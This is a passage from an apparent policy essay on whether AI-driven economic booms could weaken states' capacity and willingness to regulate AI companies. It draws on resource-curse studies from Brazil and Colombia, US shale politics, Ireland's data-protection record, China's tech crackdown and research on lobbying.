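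Very little of this shows up in the census or in administrative records. Rubbish collection improved, but water supply, sewerage and housing quality did not, and a larger share of people lived in slums. An extra million reais in 2000 was associated with three more teachers and two more classrooms in 2005, but that result disappears when the comparison uses changes over time instead of levels. If mayors had handed out the money in equal shares, each real per person would have raised everyone's income by a real. Instead, incomes in the poorest fifth of households rose by about ten centavos, and average income did not detectably rise.

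Caselli and Michaels call the difference "missing money" and suspect that mayors used it to buy political support or stole it. Their evidence for theft is circumstantial. In 2008, the authorities accused senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest oil producer, of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. In a 2004 survey there, 66% of respondents underestimated how much oil money the municipality received. The study's sample is also small, and the estimates become too imprecise to use if the two areas that produce the most oil per person are excluded.

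They found that the oil municipalities didn't noticeably cut local taxes, which counts against the simplest version of the rentier theory. The windfall therefore seems to have been wasted without weakening tax collection.

Windfalls other than oil can also cause this kind of waste. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) studied federal grants to Brazilian towns. The grants jump at fixed population thresholds, the lowest of which is 10,189 inhabitants, so a town just above a threshold should get more than a nearly identical town just below it. Federal audits of municipalities chosen by lottery give a measure of corruption that doesn't depend on local reports. A 10% increase in grants raised the incidence of severe corruption by 7.3 percentage points and lowered the share of challengers with a college degree by 2.7 points, yet it raised the incumbent's chance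 of re-election by 4 points.

Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters see public services but can't see theft, so a mayor with a bigger budget can steal more and still deliver what voters expect. The bigger budget also makes office more attractive to people who would steal, so the challengers get worse and the incumbent looks better by comparison. In line with the model, voters punished exposed corruption less in towns just above the thresholds. But the effect on challengers may not be general. *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, a study of Brazilian oil royalties, found no decline in candidate quality.

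Neither study looks at a regulator, but hidden waste could well be a bigger problem for one. Voters can see whether a school has a roof, but very few could tell whether a government had tested an AI model competently. An AI agency could therefore waste a large budget for years without any politician losing an election over it.

### Money from taxpayers and money from elsewhere

In *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?*, Gadenne (2016) tested whether these towns would have wasted any money they got, using a Brazilian programme that paid for better local tax administration. Municipalities chose when to apply, but constraints on the programme's side decided when they could start, so Gadenne could compare municipalities before and after a start date they did not fully control. Five years after investing one real in its tax office, a municipality was collecting about one extra real every year.

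Municipalities in the programme ended up with 4 to 5% more school infrastructure, and its quality improved. Federal grants of the same size had no effect on schools, even though municipalities were equally free to choose how to spend both kinds of money. The difference was smaller in places with a local radio station, which suggests that citizens keep a closer eye on money they know about. However, Litschig and Morrison found that the same federal grants did improve education in the 1980s.

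*Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) makes a similar comparison in Colombia. Local property tax revenue jumps when a national agency periodically reassesses each municipality's property values, while oil royalties rise and fall with the world price. Neither change has much to do with how well the mayor governs. An extra peso of property tax improved school enrolment and water quality at least ten times as much as an extra peso of royalties, although the law reserved the royalties for education, health and water until municipalities met set targets. Extra royalties also made a disciplinary agency more likely to prosecute the mayor and remove them from office.

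Martínez notes contrary evidence from Norwegian municipalities. When they received more money from hydropower, their spending became less efficient, but by less than when their other revenue increased. So windfalls aren't always worse than taxes, and may be worse mainly where voters know little about the budget or can't do much about it.

These studies concern how well governments spend. Besley and Persson's prediction is about whether governments invest in tax collection, and *Revenue Slumps and Fiscal Capacity* (Ferraz, Foremny and Santini, 2024) comes closest to testing it. A 2007 population count moved some Brazilian municipalities into a different federal grant bracket. Those that moved down lost 9% of their federal grants on average. For each real they lost, they collected 97 cents more in local taxes, partly by paying tax auditors more and pursuing people who hadn't paid. Municipalities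 that moved up gained 18%, and they spent more without changing their taxes.

It seems, then, that windfall money had kept these towns from building tax offices they were able to build. In about 85% of municipalities, more than a fifth of the urban property tax went unpaid, so there was a lot of room to collect more. A rich country that already collects most of the tax it is owed couldn't replace lost revenue so easily.

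Colombia's experience was less encouraging. *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast* (Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter Gascón, 2025) studies a 2012 reform that moved royalties from some municipalities to others. Municipalities that lost money taxed more but didn't make up the whole loss. Those that gained money taxed so much less that their total income didn't change. *Avoiding a Natural Resource Curse* follows 1,078 municipalities through the same reform and finds that oil and mining municipalities with efficient administrations taxed more than those without. As in Besley and Persson's model, the effect of a windfall depends on the institutions that receive it.

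### Booms that did build states

The evidence from comparing whole countries is more divided. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea that oil and minerals make countries authoritarian. Earlier studies had mostly compared oil states with other states. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. In some tests, they became more democratic.

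Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil's effect on democracy had changed over time. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and rulers began to receive the money. When Andersen and Ross repeated the analysis and let oil's effect differ before and after about 1980, oil did appear to hinder democracy in the later period. Both sides studied democracy, not administrative competence, so their results provide little direct evidence about regulators. But if Andersen and Ross are right, a valuable industry does this kind of damage only once its profits reach the state.

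Chirkova reviewed the wider literature and concluded that nobody has settled whether resources harm countries on average, but that almost all recent authors agree they are dangerous for countries with weak institutions.

Ryan Saylor's book *State Building in Boom Times* (2014) looks at how commodity booms strengthened some states, comparing Argentina, Chile and Colombia with Ghana, Mauritius and Nigeria. Exporters in a boom often want things that only a state can provide well, such as railways, ports or reliable credit. If the exporters belong to the coalition that governs, the state learns to provide them. This happened in Chile and Mauritius. In Ghana and Nigeria, the farmers who grew the export crops had little influence over the government, which used state marketing boards to take much of their income and built little in return.

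If this argument holds for AI, growth could strengthen governments without necessarily making them better at regulating it. AI companies want power lines, quick building permits and protection against the theft of their models, and a government close to them might get much better at providing all three. Some of what it learns might also help it regulate, because officials who protect models from theft have to understand how companies store them. But Saylor's exporters got the kind of state they asked for, and few industries ask for inspectors who can stop a product.

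Norway is the most famous success. It found its first large oil field in 1969 and now has a sovereign wealth fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Before the discovery, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and a press that followed what the government did. It also had experience regulating hydropower. From 1906 it had required private investors to obtain concessions for waterfalls, and many of the resulting power stations were to pass to the state after a fixed term. When the oil price jumped in the 1970s, Norway added a special tax on oil profits, and oil companies today pay a marginal rate of 78%. It later separated safety regulation from the management of oil resources.

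Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry, doubts that countries in a very different position could copy Norway's approach. Oil did not create the institutions that handled it well, and a country that waits for the money before building such institutions may find that the money makes them harder to build. Democracy alone is not enough to ensure that a windfall is handled well. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958, but by Chirkova's account its income per person peaked in 1977, and its democratic institutions gradually eroded after 1998.

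### The "intelligence curse"

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the rentier argument to AI and call the result the "intelligence curse". They argue that governments fund schools, roads and fair courts largely because productive citizens pay taxes and because citizens can vote governments out or revolt. If AI did nearly all the work, revenue would come from AI companies and the companies that use their systems. Educating people would then bring the government no return, and people without income would have little power to demand anything.

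They suggest watching where government revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In their view, the curse would be taking hold if taxes on AI companies reached shares like these. The chip boom is already moving South Korea's revenue in this direction, though not by replacing workers.

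Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be stronger than the original. Because oil runs out, a far-sighted ruler has a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and an oil state still needs people to extract the oil and protect the ruler. AI does not run out, and it could eventually replace soldiers and civil servants as well.

Oil states' records vary more than the name "curse" implies. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and rulers who had both been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the wealth when they face a serious threat of revolt. Drago and Laine answer that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons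 would reduce that threat, leaving democratic institutions as the main protection.

The argument is about whether governments would care for their citizens, a much larger question than whether they could regulate AI companies. A government could neglect schools and still control AI tightly, if only to protect itself. The argument matters for regulation mainly because a government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes would be less accountable to them, so they would find it harder to make it confront the companies that fund it.

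### How AI profits differ from oil

In most countries the state owns the oil in the ground, but AI profits belong to private companies, and a government gets a share only if it can tax them. AI profits therefore count as private income in Besley and Persson's model ($w$ in the formula), so an AI boom raises the return on a better tax office, the opposite of the effect of an oil boom. A government that wants the money has to employ people who can work out where a multinational really earns its profits, and those skills are also useful for regulation.

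The effect could be small, though, if a few huge companies earned most of the profits. A government needs only a small staff to collect a lot of tax from a few large companies, which is partly why oil revenue is so convenient. A few hundred specialists might be enough to tax these companies, and they would learn little about the rest of the economy.

AI companies can also move profits and new investment abroad. By contrast, Norway could raise its tax on oil profits because companies couldn't move the oil fields. Governments that can't raise taxes on AI profits may avoid the resource curse only because they never receive the windfall. They would resemble the oil-producing countries of the 1950s, which may have escaped some of the political damage that Andersen and Ross describe because foreign companies kept most of the profits.

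The Brazilian and Colombian windfalls also added to existing revenue, whereas AI may reduce revenue from wage taxes. In the closest evidence available, Ferraz and colleagues found that municipalities that lost money responded by collecting taxes better. If revenue from wage taxes fell before revenue from taxes on AI profits rose, governments might be pushed to improve in the same way. This reading is optimistic, because those municipalities could collect taxes that people already owed, while a country that lost its main tax base would have to create new taxes.

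Citizens would probably still lose some control over government. In the studies by Gadenne and Martínez, the most likely reason tax money did more good is that voters knew about it and felt it was theirs. People who pay little or no income tax may watch the budget less closely, even if the state employs excellent corporate auditors. A consumption tax, which Korinek and Lockwood recommend for other reasons, might preserve some of that attention, because everyone who buys anything would still pay it.

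Most of the countries with the largest AI industries start from a better position than the towns in these studies. The United States, South Korea and Taiwan all have large tax administrations and competitive elections, so Norway is in some ways the closer comparison. Taiwan's cash payments don't make the state more capable, but they give residents far more of the money than Brazil's oil towns appear to have done. A poor country that suddenly received large payments for hosting data centres would be more like the Brazilian towns.

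No study covers a windfall on the scale of explosive growth. Brollo and colleagues, for example, estimate the effects of a 10% increase in grants. Delay in taxing a windfall is a problem even for well-run countries. Norway introduced its special oil tax six years after the 1969 discovery. In that time, an economy growing at 30% a year would become almost five times as large.

Oil revenue can also free a government from depending on its citizens for money. A government that taxed AI successfully would still depend on taxpayers, but they might be ten companies instead of a hundred million workers. It would then have good reason to please the same companies its AI regulator would have to oversee.

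## Does dependence on a booming industry weaken regulation?

If AI companies produced most of a country's growth, they would have a great deal of structural power, the influence that comes from being needed. The effect of structural power on regulation is hard to measure, because lenient rules may have allowed the industry to grow large in the first place. The US shale gas boom avoids much of this problem because it came suddenly and only to places with gas in the rock beneath them.

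### Why officials might hold back

The political scientist Charles Lindblom set out the modern version of the argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, company owners decide whether to invest, where to build and which technology to use. Governments need that investment but can't order anyone to build a factory, so they offer subsidies, tax rebates and publicly funded research. According to a 1978 review of the book in The New York Review of Books, companies can threaten to perform badly, so governments mostly have to accommodate them. Often nobody needs to make the threat, because a minister who expects a rule to reduce investment before the next election may drop it without hearing from a lobbyist.

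Marsh, Akram and Birkett (2016) point out in *The Structural Power of Business* that Lindblom thought business and government bargain with each other. Business doesn't always win, in his view, because governments also have things that companies need, such as legitimacy and the power to make policy. Marsh and colleagues add that people understand their interests through the ideas they hold. The prospect of losing investment can influence officials only if they believe that a rule would drive it away. This matters for AI because nobody knows how much investment a given safety rule would drive away.

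Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) tested the logic with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*. They concluded that, with the right taxes and transfers, a government can divide consumption between workers and owners in almost any way without reducing investment. But investment falls if owners expect such a policy before it takes effect.

Suppose a company's owners can take out $100 now, or invest the money and take out $110 next year. A permanent 30% tax on whatever they take out reduces these amounts to $70 and $77, so investing still pays 10% more. If the government instead announces today that the tax will start next year, the owners can have $100 now or $77 next year, so they will take the money now.

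Safety rules may work differently from taxes, since a company that expects strict licensing in two years might hurry to build before then. Either way, a law that takes as long to pass as the EU's AI Act gives companies plenty of time to react.

Explosive growth would also increase the output lost to delay. If a rule set the whole economy back by three months, output would be about 0.5% lower than without the delay in an economy growing at 2% a year, and about 6% lower in one growing at 30%. US output fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007–09. Voters would probably mind the 6% shortfall much less than a recession, because their country would still be getting richer, but finance officials would notice it.

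Business power also depends on how closely the public is watching. The political scientist Mark A. Smith studied more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, had taken a position. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, argues that companies do best in "quiet politics", on questions that few voters follow. Voters notice a plan to build a data centre next to their town, but most AI safety rules concern less visible questions, such as how an agency should test a model's hacking skills.

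### What shale gas did to environmental votes

Fracking releases oil or gas by pumping water and chemicals into rock. In *The Broad Impact of a Narrow Conflict*, Cooper, Kim and Urpelainen (2018) studied how it affected politics around the Marcellus Shale, a formation under Pennsylvania and neighbouring states. Companies didn't realise how much gas the shale held until 2008, after a geologist at Pennsylvania State University published a much higher estimate. They drilled six shale wells in Pennsylvania in 2005 and 1,221 in 2010.

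The fracking boom could have either raised or lowered support for regulation. Fracking can pollute water, which gave people a reason to want stricter rules, but it also brought royalties, jobs and tax revenue.

Cooper and colleagues compared congressional districts just inside the boundary of the shale with neighbouring districts just outside it. The sample covered 55 districts in 14 states, and a district counted as having shale if the formation lay under at least a fifth of its area. They looked at how each district's member of the House of Representatives voted on environmental bills in 2003–04, before the boom, and in 2010–11, when it was well under way. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had already classified each vote as for or against the environment. District boundaries stayed the same throughout, so politicians can't have redrawn them in response to the gas.

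| Chance of a pro-environment vote | 2003–04 | 2010–11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with shale | 43% | 33% | −10 points |
| Neighbouring districts without shale | 38% | 43% | +5 points |

Support fell by 10 points where there was shale and rose by 5 where there was none, a difference of 15 points. Estimates of the effect range from 15 to 20 points across versions of the main analysis, which allow for lasting differences between districts and for separate trends in each state.

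The effect came mostly from changes in who held the seat, rather than from legislators changing their minds. Compared with their neighbours, shale districts became 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to have a Republican representative. By 2013 the average House Democrat took the environmental side almost 90% of the time and the average Republican less than 10%, so a 26-point shift towards Republicans is enough to explain the whole effect. In districts that the same party held throughout, the effect was about 8 points, and it shrank to a statistically insignificant 3.5 once the analysis allowed for state trends.

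The new members also held their party's views on other issues. Support fell by 18 points on bills about energy and drilling and by 7 points on bills about unrelated matters such as wildlife and oceans, so a local dispute over gas may have weakened support for protecting the sea. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ.

### Voters, donors and state laws

Fedaseyeu, Gilje and Strahan (2015) found the same pattern over a wider area in *Voter Preferences and Political Change*, which covers elections from 1996 to 2012 in the seven states with large shale booms. Republicans held less than half of the House seats in boom areas in 1996 and more than 80% by 2012, while their share elsewhere in the same states stayed at about half. A boom raised a Democratic incumbent's chance of losing the seat by almost 23 percentage points but did not affect a Republican incumbent's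 chance. Ratings from seven interest groups show that representatives from boom areas also became more conservative on civil rights, labour and taxes. Almost all of this change came from new representatives replacing old ones, because individual politicians' ratings barely changed.

The sums were large enough to change how people voted. In one part of Louisiana, the payment for signing a drilling lease rose within a year from a few hundred dollars an acre to between $10,000 and $30,000. At the top rate, the owner of a square mile would have received $19.2 million upfront, plus a quarter of the value of any gas produced.

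Fracking also affected who took part in politics. *How Fracking Increased Inequality in Political Participation*, a JOP Blog post by Michael Sances and Hye Young You, reports that turnout in presidential elections fell by one or two points in fracking areas, and by as much as ten among the most liberal voters. In the states with the most fracking, individual donations to Republicans rose by about 20% and donations to Democrats fell by a similar amount. Some of the shift in election results may therefore have come from liberals staying at home. Sances and You suspect that the fall in turnout had to do with less competitive elections and declining levels of education in these areas.

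Votes in Congress don't always lead to rules. Zacher (2023), in *The US Political Economy of Climate Change*, studied state laws and regulations. A US state can't write its own emission standards for cars, but it can adopt California's, which are stricter than the federal ones. By 2015, 15 states including California had these standards. Zacher estimates that having shale under more than 10% of its area made a state 26 percentage points less likely to adopt them, and having it under more than 20% made a state 22 points less likely. Smaller deposits had no clear effect. States with shale also set their requirements for the share of electricity from renewable sources about 2 percentage points lower, but Zacher considers this result only suggestive because the data start in 1999.

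The gap in car standards opened because other states tightened their rules and states with a lot of shale didn't follow. The shale states mostly did not repeal anything. A similar effect would be easy to miss in an AI boom, since a country's rules can fall behind without anyone voting to weaken them. However, the gap began to open in 2004, when companies were extracting very little shale gas outside Texas, so part of it may have another cause.

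### How far the fracking evidence carries

These studies support the claim that dependence weakens regulation, but they don't necessarily support Lindblom's explanation that officials in power become cautious. Around the Marcellus Shale, officials barely changed their behavior, and voters replaced them. Zacher's results could reflect cautious officials, lobbying or public opinion, and Zacher doesn't try to separate these causes.

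Party politics probably made the effect larger. Cooper and colleagues expect that in a less polarised country, candidates could support drilling without opposing every other environmental rule. In the United States, AI doesn't yet divide the parties as clearly as the environment does, so an AI boom might affect a narrower range of votes.

The finding about who won seats also rests on a single election after the boom, in 2010, when Republicans made large gains across the country. Comparing neighbouring districts removes the effect of that wave only if it was equally strong on both sides of the boundary. Shale also overlaps with coal, especially in West Virginia, where Democratic climate policy was unpopular for other reasons. Cooper and colleagues respond that there were coal districts on both sides. Fedaseyeu and colleagues cover a longer period, which helps, but Cooper and colleagues object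 that this study compares places where companies actually drilled, which depends partly on how strict the rules already were.

All these effects are differences between places, so the studies could not detect a change in opinion that cheap gas caused equally everywhere. Local changes can add up, and Fedaseyeu and colleagues link shale to 17 House seats that moved from Democrats to Republicans. But Republicans won 247 of the 435 seats in 2014, so they would have kept their majority without those 17.

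New York shows that a state can have a resource and still restrict the industry that extracts it. Governor Andrew Cuomo banned fracking in 2014, six weeks after his re-election. The ban was popular in New York City and unpopular in poor towns near the Pennsylvania border, some of which threatened to secede. Most of the state's voters had little to gain from gas, and the state had many other sources of income.

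### How much of US growth comes from AI?

The venture capitalist David Sacks made an unusually direct argument from structural power in May 2026, two months after he stepped down as President Trump's chief adviser on AI. He wrote that AI had produced 75% of US growth in the first quarter and that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He added that polls might show AI was unpopular, but growth was popular. According to *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026), he had made a similar case to lawmakers and technology executives towards the end of his time in office.

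The economy grew at an annual rate of 2% that quarter. Investment in computers and related equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points, which could be the source of a figure of about 75%. But these categories include ordinary office computers and research on new drugs. Consumer spending contributed 1.08 points, or 54% of growth by the same arithmetic. The two shares add up to 130% because other parts of the calculation, such as imports, can be negative. So the 75% figure doesn't mean that everything else contributed only 25%.

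The main dispute is over imports. GDP counts only what a country produces, so if an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million and US GDP stays the same. If half of the 1.52 points went on imported equipment, the net contribution would be 0.76 points, or 38% of growth. In *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, calls the import share an open question. It estimates that AI investment, together with extra spending by people whose AI shares have risen, adds more than a percentage point to growth, and warns that a fall in share prices could end both the investment and the extra spending.

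Estimates for 2025 vary even more. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year, though it was only about 4% of the economy. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the net contribution of AI investment to growth over the whole year at close to zero, because so much of the equipment was imported.

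Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow even from his own figure. If AI investment had stayed level instead of rising, and nothing else had changed, the economy would still have grown, but by about 0.5% instead of 2%. A sudden collapse in AI investment would do much more damage, especially if share prices fell too, but few proposed AI rules would cause anything close to a collapse. A requirement to test models for dangerous abilities before release might delay some revenue, but companies would still build the data centres.

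The argument may still persuade officials, who have to judge the risk before economists settle the numbers. A minister who believes the 75% figure will act on it even if it is wrong. The claim would also be closer to the truth in an explosive boom, because AI would then account for most of the growth.

### Would voters protect AI as they protected shale?

Data centres are the closest equivalent of gas wells, but they have few supporters, and voters have opposed them in local ballots. Bove cites a count by the American Edge Project, which campaigns for the technology industry, of nearly 2,800 data centres announced or under construction in the United States. The group expects them to create 4.7 million temporary jobs and almost 700,000 permanent ones, or about 250 permanent jobs per data centre. Researchers at the Brookings Institution find that the local benefits of a large data centre decline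 substantially once construction ends.

Fracking did not create many more jobs than that. Cooper and colleagues cite an estimate of 500,000 to 600,000 nationwide. They also cite research finding that royalties raised incomes in Pennsylvania's gas counties more than employment did. So the important difference may be that thousands of families around the Marcellus Shale owned a share of the gas, while a family that lives near a data centre owns no share of the AI.

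Some people depend on AI's success. Data centres provide jobs for construction workers and, in some places, a lot of property tax for local governments. Anyone with a pension invested in shares probably owns part of several AI companies, though the richest tenth of American households own most of the shares. These groups are spread across the country, while the noise and the demand for electricity and water affect particular towns. This suggests that local politicians will often oppose data centres, and national politicians who worry about growth will defend them. National governments can overrule towns, much as the state of Oklahoma did when it stopped its cities and counties from banning fracking.

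The mechanism that Cooper and colleagues describe could work in reverse. If a fight over electricity bills brought opponents of data centres into office, and those politicians were also more sceptical of AI in general, the result could be stricter rules on the models themselves. So far, however, views on data centres and views on AI in general often don't align.

Explosive growth might create a large group of voters with a financial stake in AI, which the industry now lacks. A government that taxed AI companies and paid part of the money to every citizen, as Taiwan is doing on a small scale with its windfall, would give everyone something like a royalty. A payment as small as Taiwan's probably changes few votes. If the payment were a large part of most people's income, voters might object to any rule that threatened it, much as landowners in Pennsylvania objected to rules that threatened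 their royalties.

### Ireland and its largest taxpayers

Ireland regulates companies that it relies on for tax revenue. Corporation tax supplied about 27% of Irish tax revenue in 2022, and ten companies paid 57% of it, or roughly 15% of all tax revenue. The tax authority doesn't name them, but observers widely believe that they include Apple and Microsoft. Since 2018, Ireland's Data Protection Commission has led EU investigations into the handling of personal data by companies with their European headquarters in Ireland, including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok.

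A government's dependence on an industry is most obvious in tax policy. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, equal to more than a quarter of the country's tax revenue that year. The Irish government and Apple both fought the order until the EU's highest court upheld it in 2024. Ireland said that it had applied its tax law correctly and wanted to give investors certainty. The government was considering future investment as well as the revenue it could collect immediately.

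The evidence on data protection is less clear. The Irish regulator initially proposed fining WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, no more than €50 million for telling users too little about what happened to their data. Regulators in other EU countries objected, and the board that represents them all required a higher fine. Ireland fined the company €225 million in 2021. Two years later, the board made the Irish regulator fine Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, although the regulator had not wanted to impose any fine.

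Dependence on these companies would explain the low proposals, but so would cautious lawyers or a small office facing very large opponents. The regulator's budget rose from less than €2 million in 2014 to about €26 million in 2023, and by 2025 it had imposed more than €4 billion in fines, although companies were still contesting several of the largest. A government that put protecting the companies it taxes above everything else would hardly have allowed this. Luxembourg, another small country that relies on multinational companies, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. The companies also chose Ireland partly for its low taxes, and they may have expected gentle regulation from the start.

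The Irish record looks more like leniency in individual cases than a refusal to regulate. Regulators from other countries corrected some of that leniency, and most of their governments collected little tax from the companies involved. An AI regulator in the country where the leading companies pay most of their taxes might have nobody above it to correct its leniency.

### China's technology crackdown

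Structural power ought to be weaker in China, where the government faces no competitive elections and controls the courts and most of the large banks. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group two days before what would have been the largest stock market flotation in history. In April 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. Later that year the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects and limited children to three hours of online games in a normal week. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

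China's economy grew by more than 8% in 2021, as it recovered from the pandemic, but by about 3% in 2022, against a target of around 5.5%. In April 2022 the Communist Party's leaders promised to support the "healthy development" of internet platforms, and in January 2023 a senior official said the campaign to correct the platforms' financial businesses was basically complete.

Another attempt to restrain the industry failed quickly. In December 2023 regulators published draft limits on spending in online games, and shares in Tencent and NetEase, China's two largest game companies, fell sharply that day. Within weeks the official in charge had reportedly lost the job, and the draft had disappeared from the regulator's website.

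China's first rules for generative AI also became softer while the economy was weak. The April 2023 draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final version, published in July, called on companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted systems that companies didn't offer to the public.

This timing fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. Pandemic lockdowns and a property slump caused most of the slowdown, and the Chinese government may have relented because the companies had already submitted to it. Competition with the United States also gave it a reason to support its own AI developers. The government became more lenient, but the laws it passed during the crackdown, including a strict one on personal data, remained in force.

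The Chinese case also suggests that an industry may have the most structural power when the economy is weak. A government can more easily give up some growth when the economy is growing fast. If a rule cut growth from 30% a year to 25%, the economy would still be more than nine times as large after ten years, instead of nearly fourteen times. Many voters might accept that in exchange for more safety. But technology platforms were only one source of China's growth in 2021, so the government could restrain them while exports and construction kept the economy growing. In an AI-driven boom, most of the extra growth would come from the industry that the government wanted to restrain. And a government that would otherwise accept 25% growth might refuse it if a rival country was growing at 30%.

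### A separate legal regime for AI

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how far this dependence might go in a tail-risk scenario, meaning one that is unlikely but very bad. The scenario starts with governments that badly need growth. Rich countries promised pensions and health care on the assumption that their economies would keep expanding, but productivity growth has slowed and populations are ageing. The US Treasury puts the federal government's unfunded obligations over the next 75 years at $79.5 trillion in today's money. Politicians can't easily cut these benefits or raise enough tax to pay for them, so they look to AI for growth. They also fear losing to China.

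In the scenario, governments keep their existing rules but exempt AI companies from the ones that slow them down, such as land-use and energy limits, copyright and data protection. Governments also help finance the leading companies, protect them from competitors and guard their models against theft, until the industry and the security services are hard to tell apart. With lighter rules and cheaper capital, AI companies can buy up suppliers and customers, and other firms want to join them. Twentieth-century laws still apply to the rest of the economy, which matters less each year.

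The exempt sector could outgrow the rest of the economy within a few years. Suppose it starts at 10% of the economy and grows by 50% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. After six years it makes up 53% of the economy, so the old rules cover less than half of output even though no legislature has repealed any of them. Total output is by then growing at about 27% a year.

Carvalho also expects taxes to increase AI companies' power. As wages disappear, the government would have to agree with the AI sector on a shift towards corporate taxes, and the companies would gain influence over how the money is spent. The Irish government is in a similar position, but with a much smaller share of its budget at stake.

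The early steps Carvalho points to are real but modest. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the next day the White House hosted the announcement of a $500 billion private plan for data centres. Neither step exempted AI companies from land-use or copyright law. The scenario also depends on a few companies keeping a large lead. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model in January 2025 that was cheap to train and free to download, Carvalho concluded that AI might turn out to be too cheap for anyone to monopolise, which would reduce the danger.

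The scenario doesn't include explosive growth either. Carvalho thinks output could even shrink if AI replaced workers and left most people with little to spend. Governments would then have given up much of their control over AI for growth that never came. The exemptions would be hard to withdraw because the companies would by then supply much of the remaining tax revenue.

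## Can the AI industry turn its wealth into favourable rules?

An industry can have structural power without lobbying, but instrumental power costs money. Explosive growth would give AI companies far more money to spend on politics and far more to gain by spending it. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, however, their spending had little effect in the contests that voters followed most closely. It may have more effect on the wording of rules, which few voters follow.

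### Why growth should bring more lobbying

Much of the cost of lobbying comes at the start. A company has to find good lobbyists, teach them its business and work out which legislators might listen, and this costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. But the benefit grows with the company. Suppose a lobbying office costs $2 million a year and raises the chance of a favourable rule by one percentage point, and the rule is worth 1% of the company's revenue. If revenue is $1 billion, the office brings in an average of $100,000 a year, less than it costs. If revenue is $100 billion, it brings in $10 million. The office breaks even at $20 billion in revenue, which a company with $5 billion would reach in a little over five years at 30% annual growth.

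*The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) covers 3,260 listed US companies between 1998 and 2006. Only 10% of them lobbied the federal government at any point in those years, and those that did had about four times the sales of the rest. Size mattered more for whether a company lobbied than for how much it spent. Among companies that lobbied, the correlation between sales and lobbying expenditure was only 0.28. An AI boom would therefore probably lead more companies to lobby, but a company that grew tenfold might not spend ten times as much on it.

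Companies that start lobbying also tend to continue, and a company that lobbied in one year had a 92% chance of lobbying in the next. Kerr and colleagues used H-1B visas, which let US employers hire skilled foreigners, to test whether the cost of starting to lobby explains this. The limit on these visas fell sharply in 2004 because an earlier law expired. Companies that already lobbied on other subjects began lobbying on visas, while companies that had never lobbied didn't start, even if they depended heavily on such workers. An AI company that opens a Washington office to fight one bill can probably use it against the next at little extra cost, and may well keep it after the boom ends.

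Lobbying spending doesn't always grow with the economy, though. *Power Law Lobbying* (Lincoln, 2020) found that companies' lobbying expenditure roughly tripled between 1998 and 2015, but it peaked in 2010 and then levelled off while the economy kept growing. A few companies account for most of the total, so AI lobbying could depend more on the decisions of a handful of companies than on the growth of the industry as a whole.

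Lobbying can also make companies richer. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, argues that a company with market power has more money for politics and more reason to spend it, because a government could take its profits away. If the company uses its influence to keep competitors out, its profits rise further. Zingales calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence. The East India Company, for example, received a 15-year monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. It kept parts of that monopoly until 1833 with the help of lobbying, bribes and a large loan to the Treasury.

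A small company in a competitive market has little reason to behave like this. According to the economics blog ProMarket's account of the theory, lobbying would usually cost such a company more than its share of the benefit, and the company has no unusual profits to spend on it.

Mergers provide some evidence for the link between market power and political spending. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, found that large and lasting increases in lobbying followed mergers, and that some companies set up their first in-house lobbying teams. According to a summary on the policy site VoxEU, the increase came from the larger companies. But a merger both makes a company bigger and removes a competitor. If many AI companies grew side by side, each would be bigger but would not necessarily have more market power, so the effect on lobbying could be weaker.

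The AI industry's ability to turn wealth into favourable rules also depends on the government's strength. In the theoretical model of *Inside the West Wing* (2022), interest groups spend more when the government becomes weaker relative to the total value of the decisions they can contest, while a stronger government takes on more contests and wins them. Explosive growth would multiply the sums at stake in each decision, but a government's political strength would not automatically grow with them.

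### What AI companies spend

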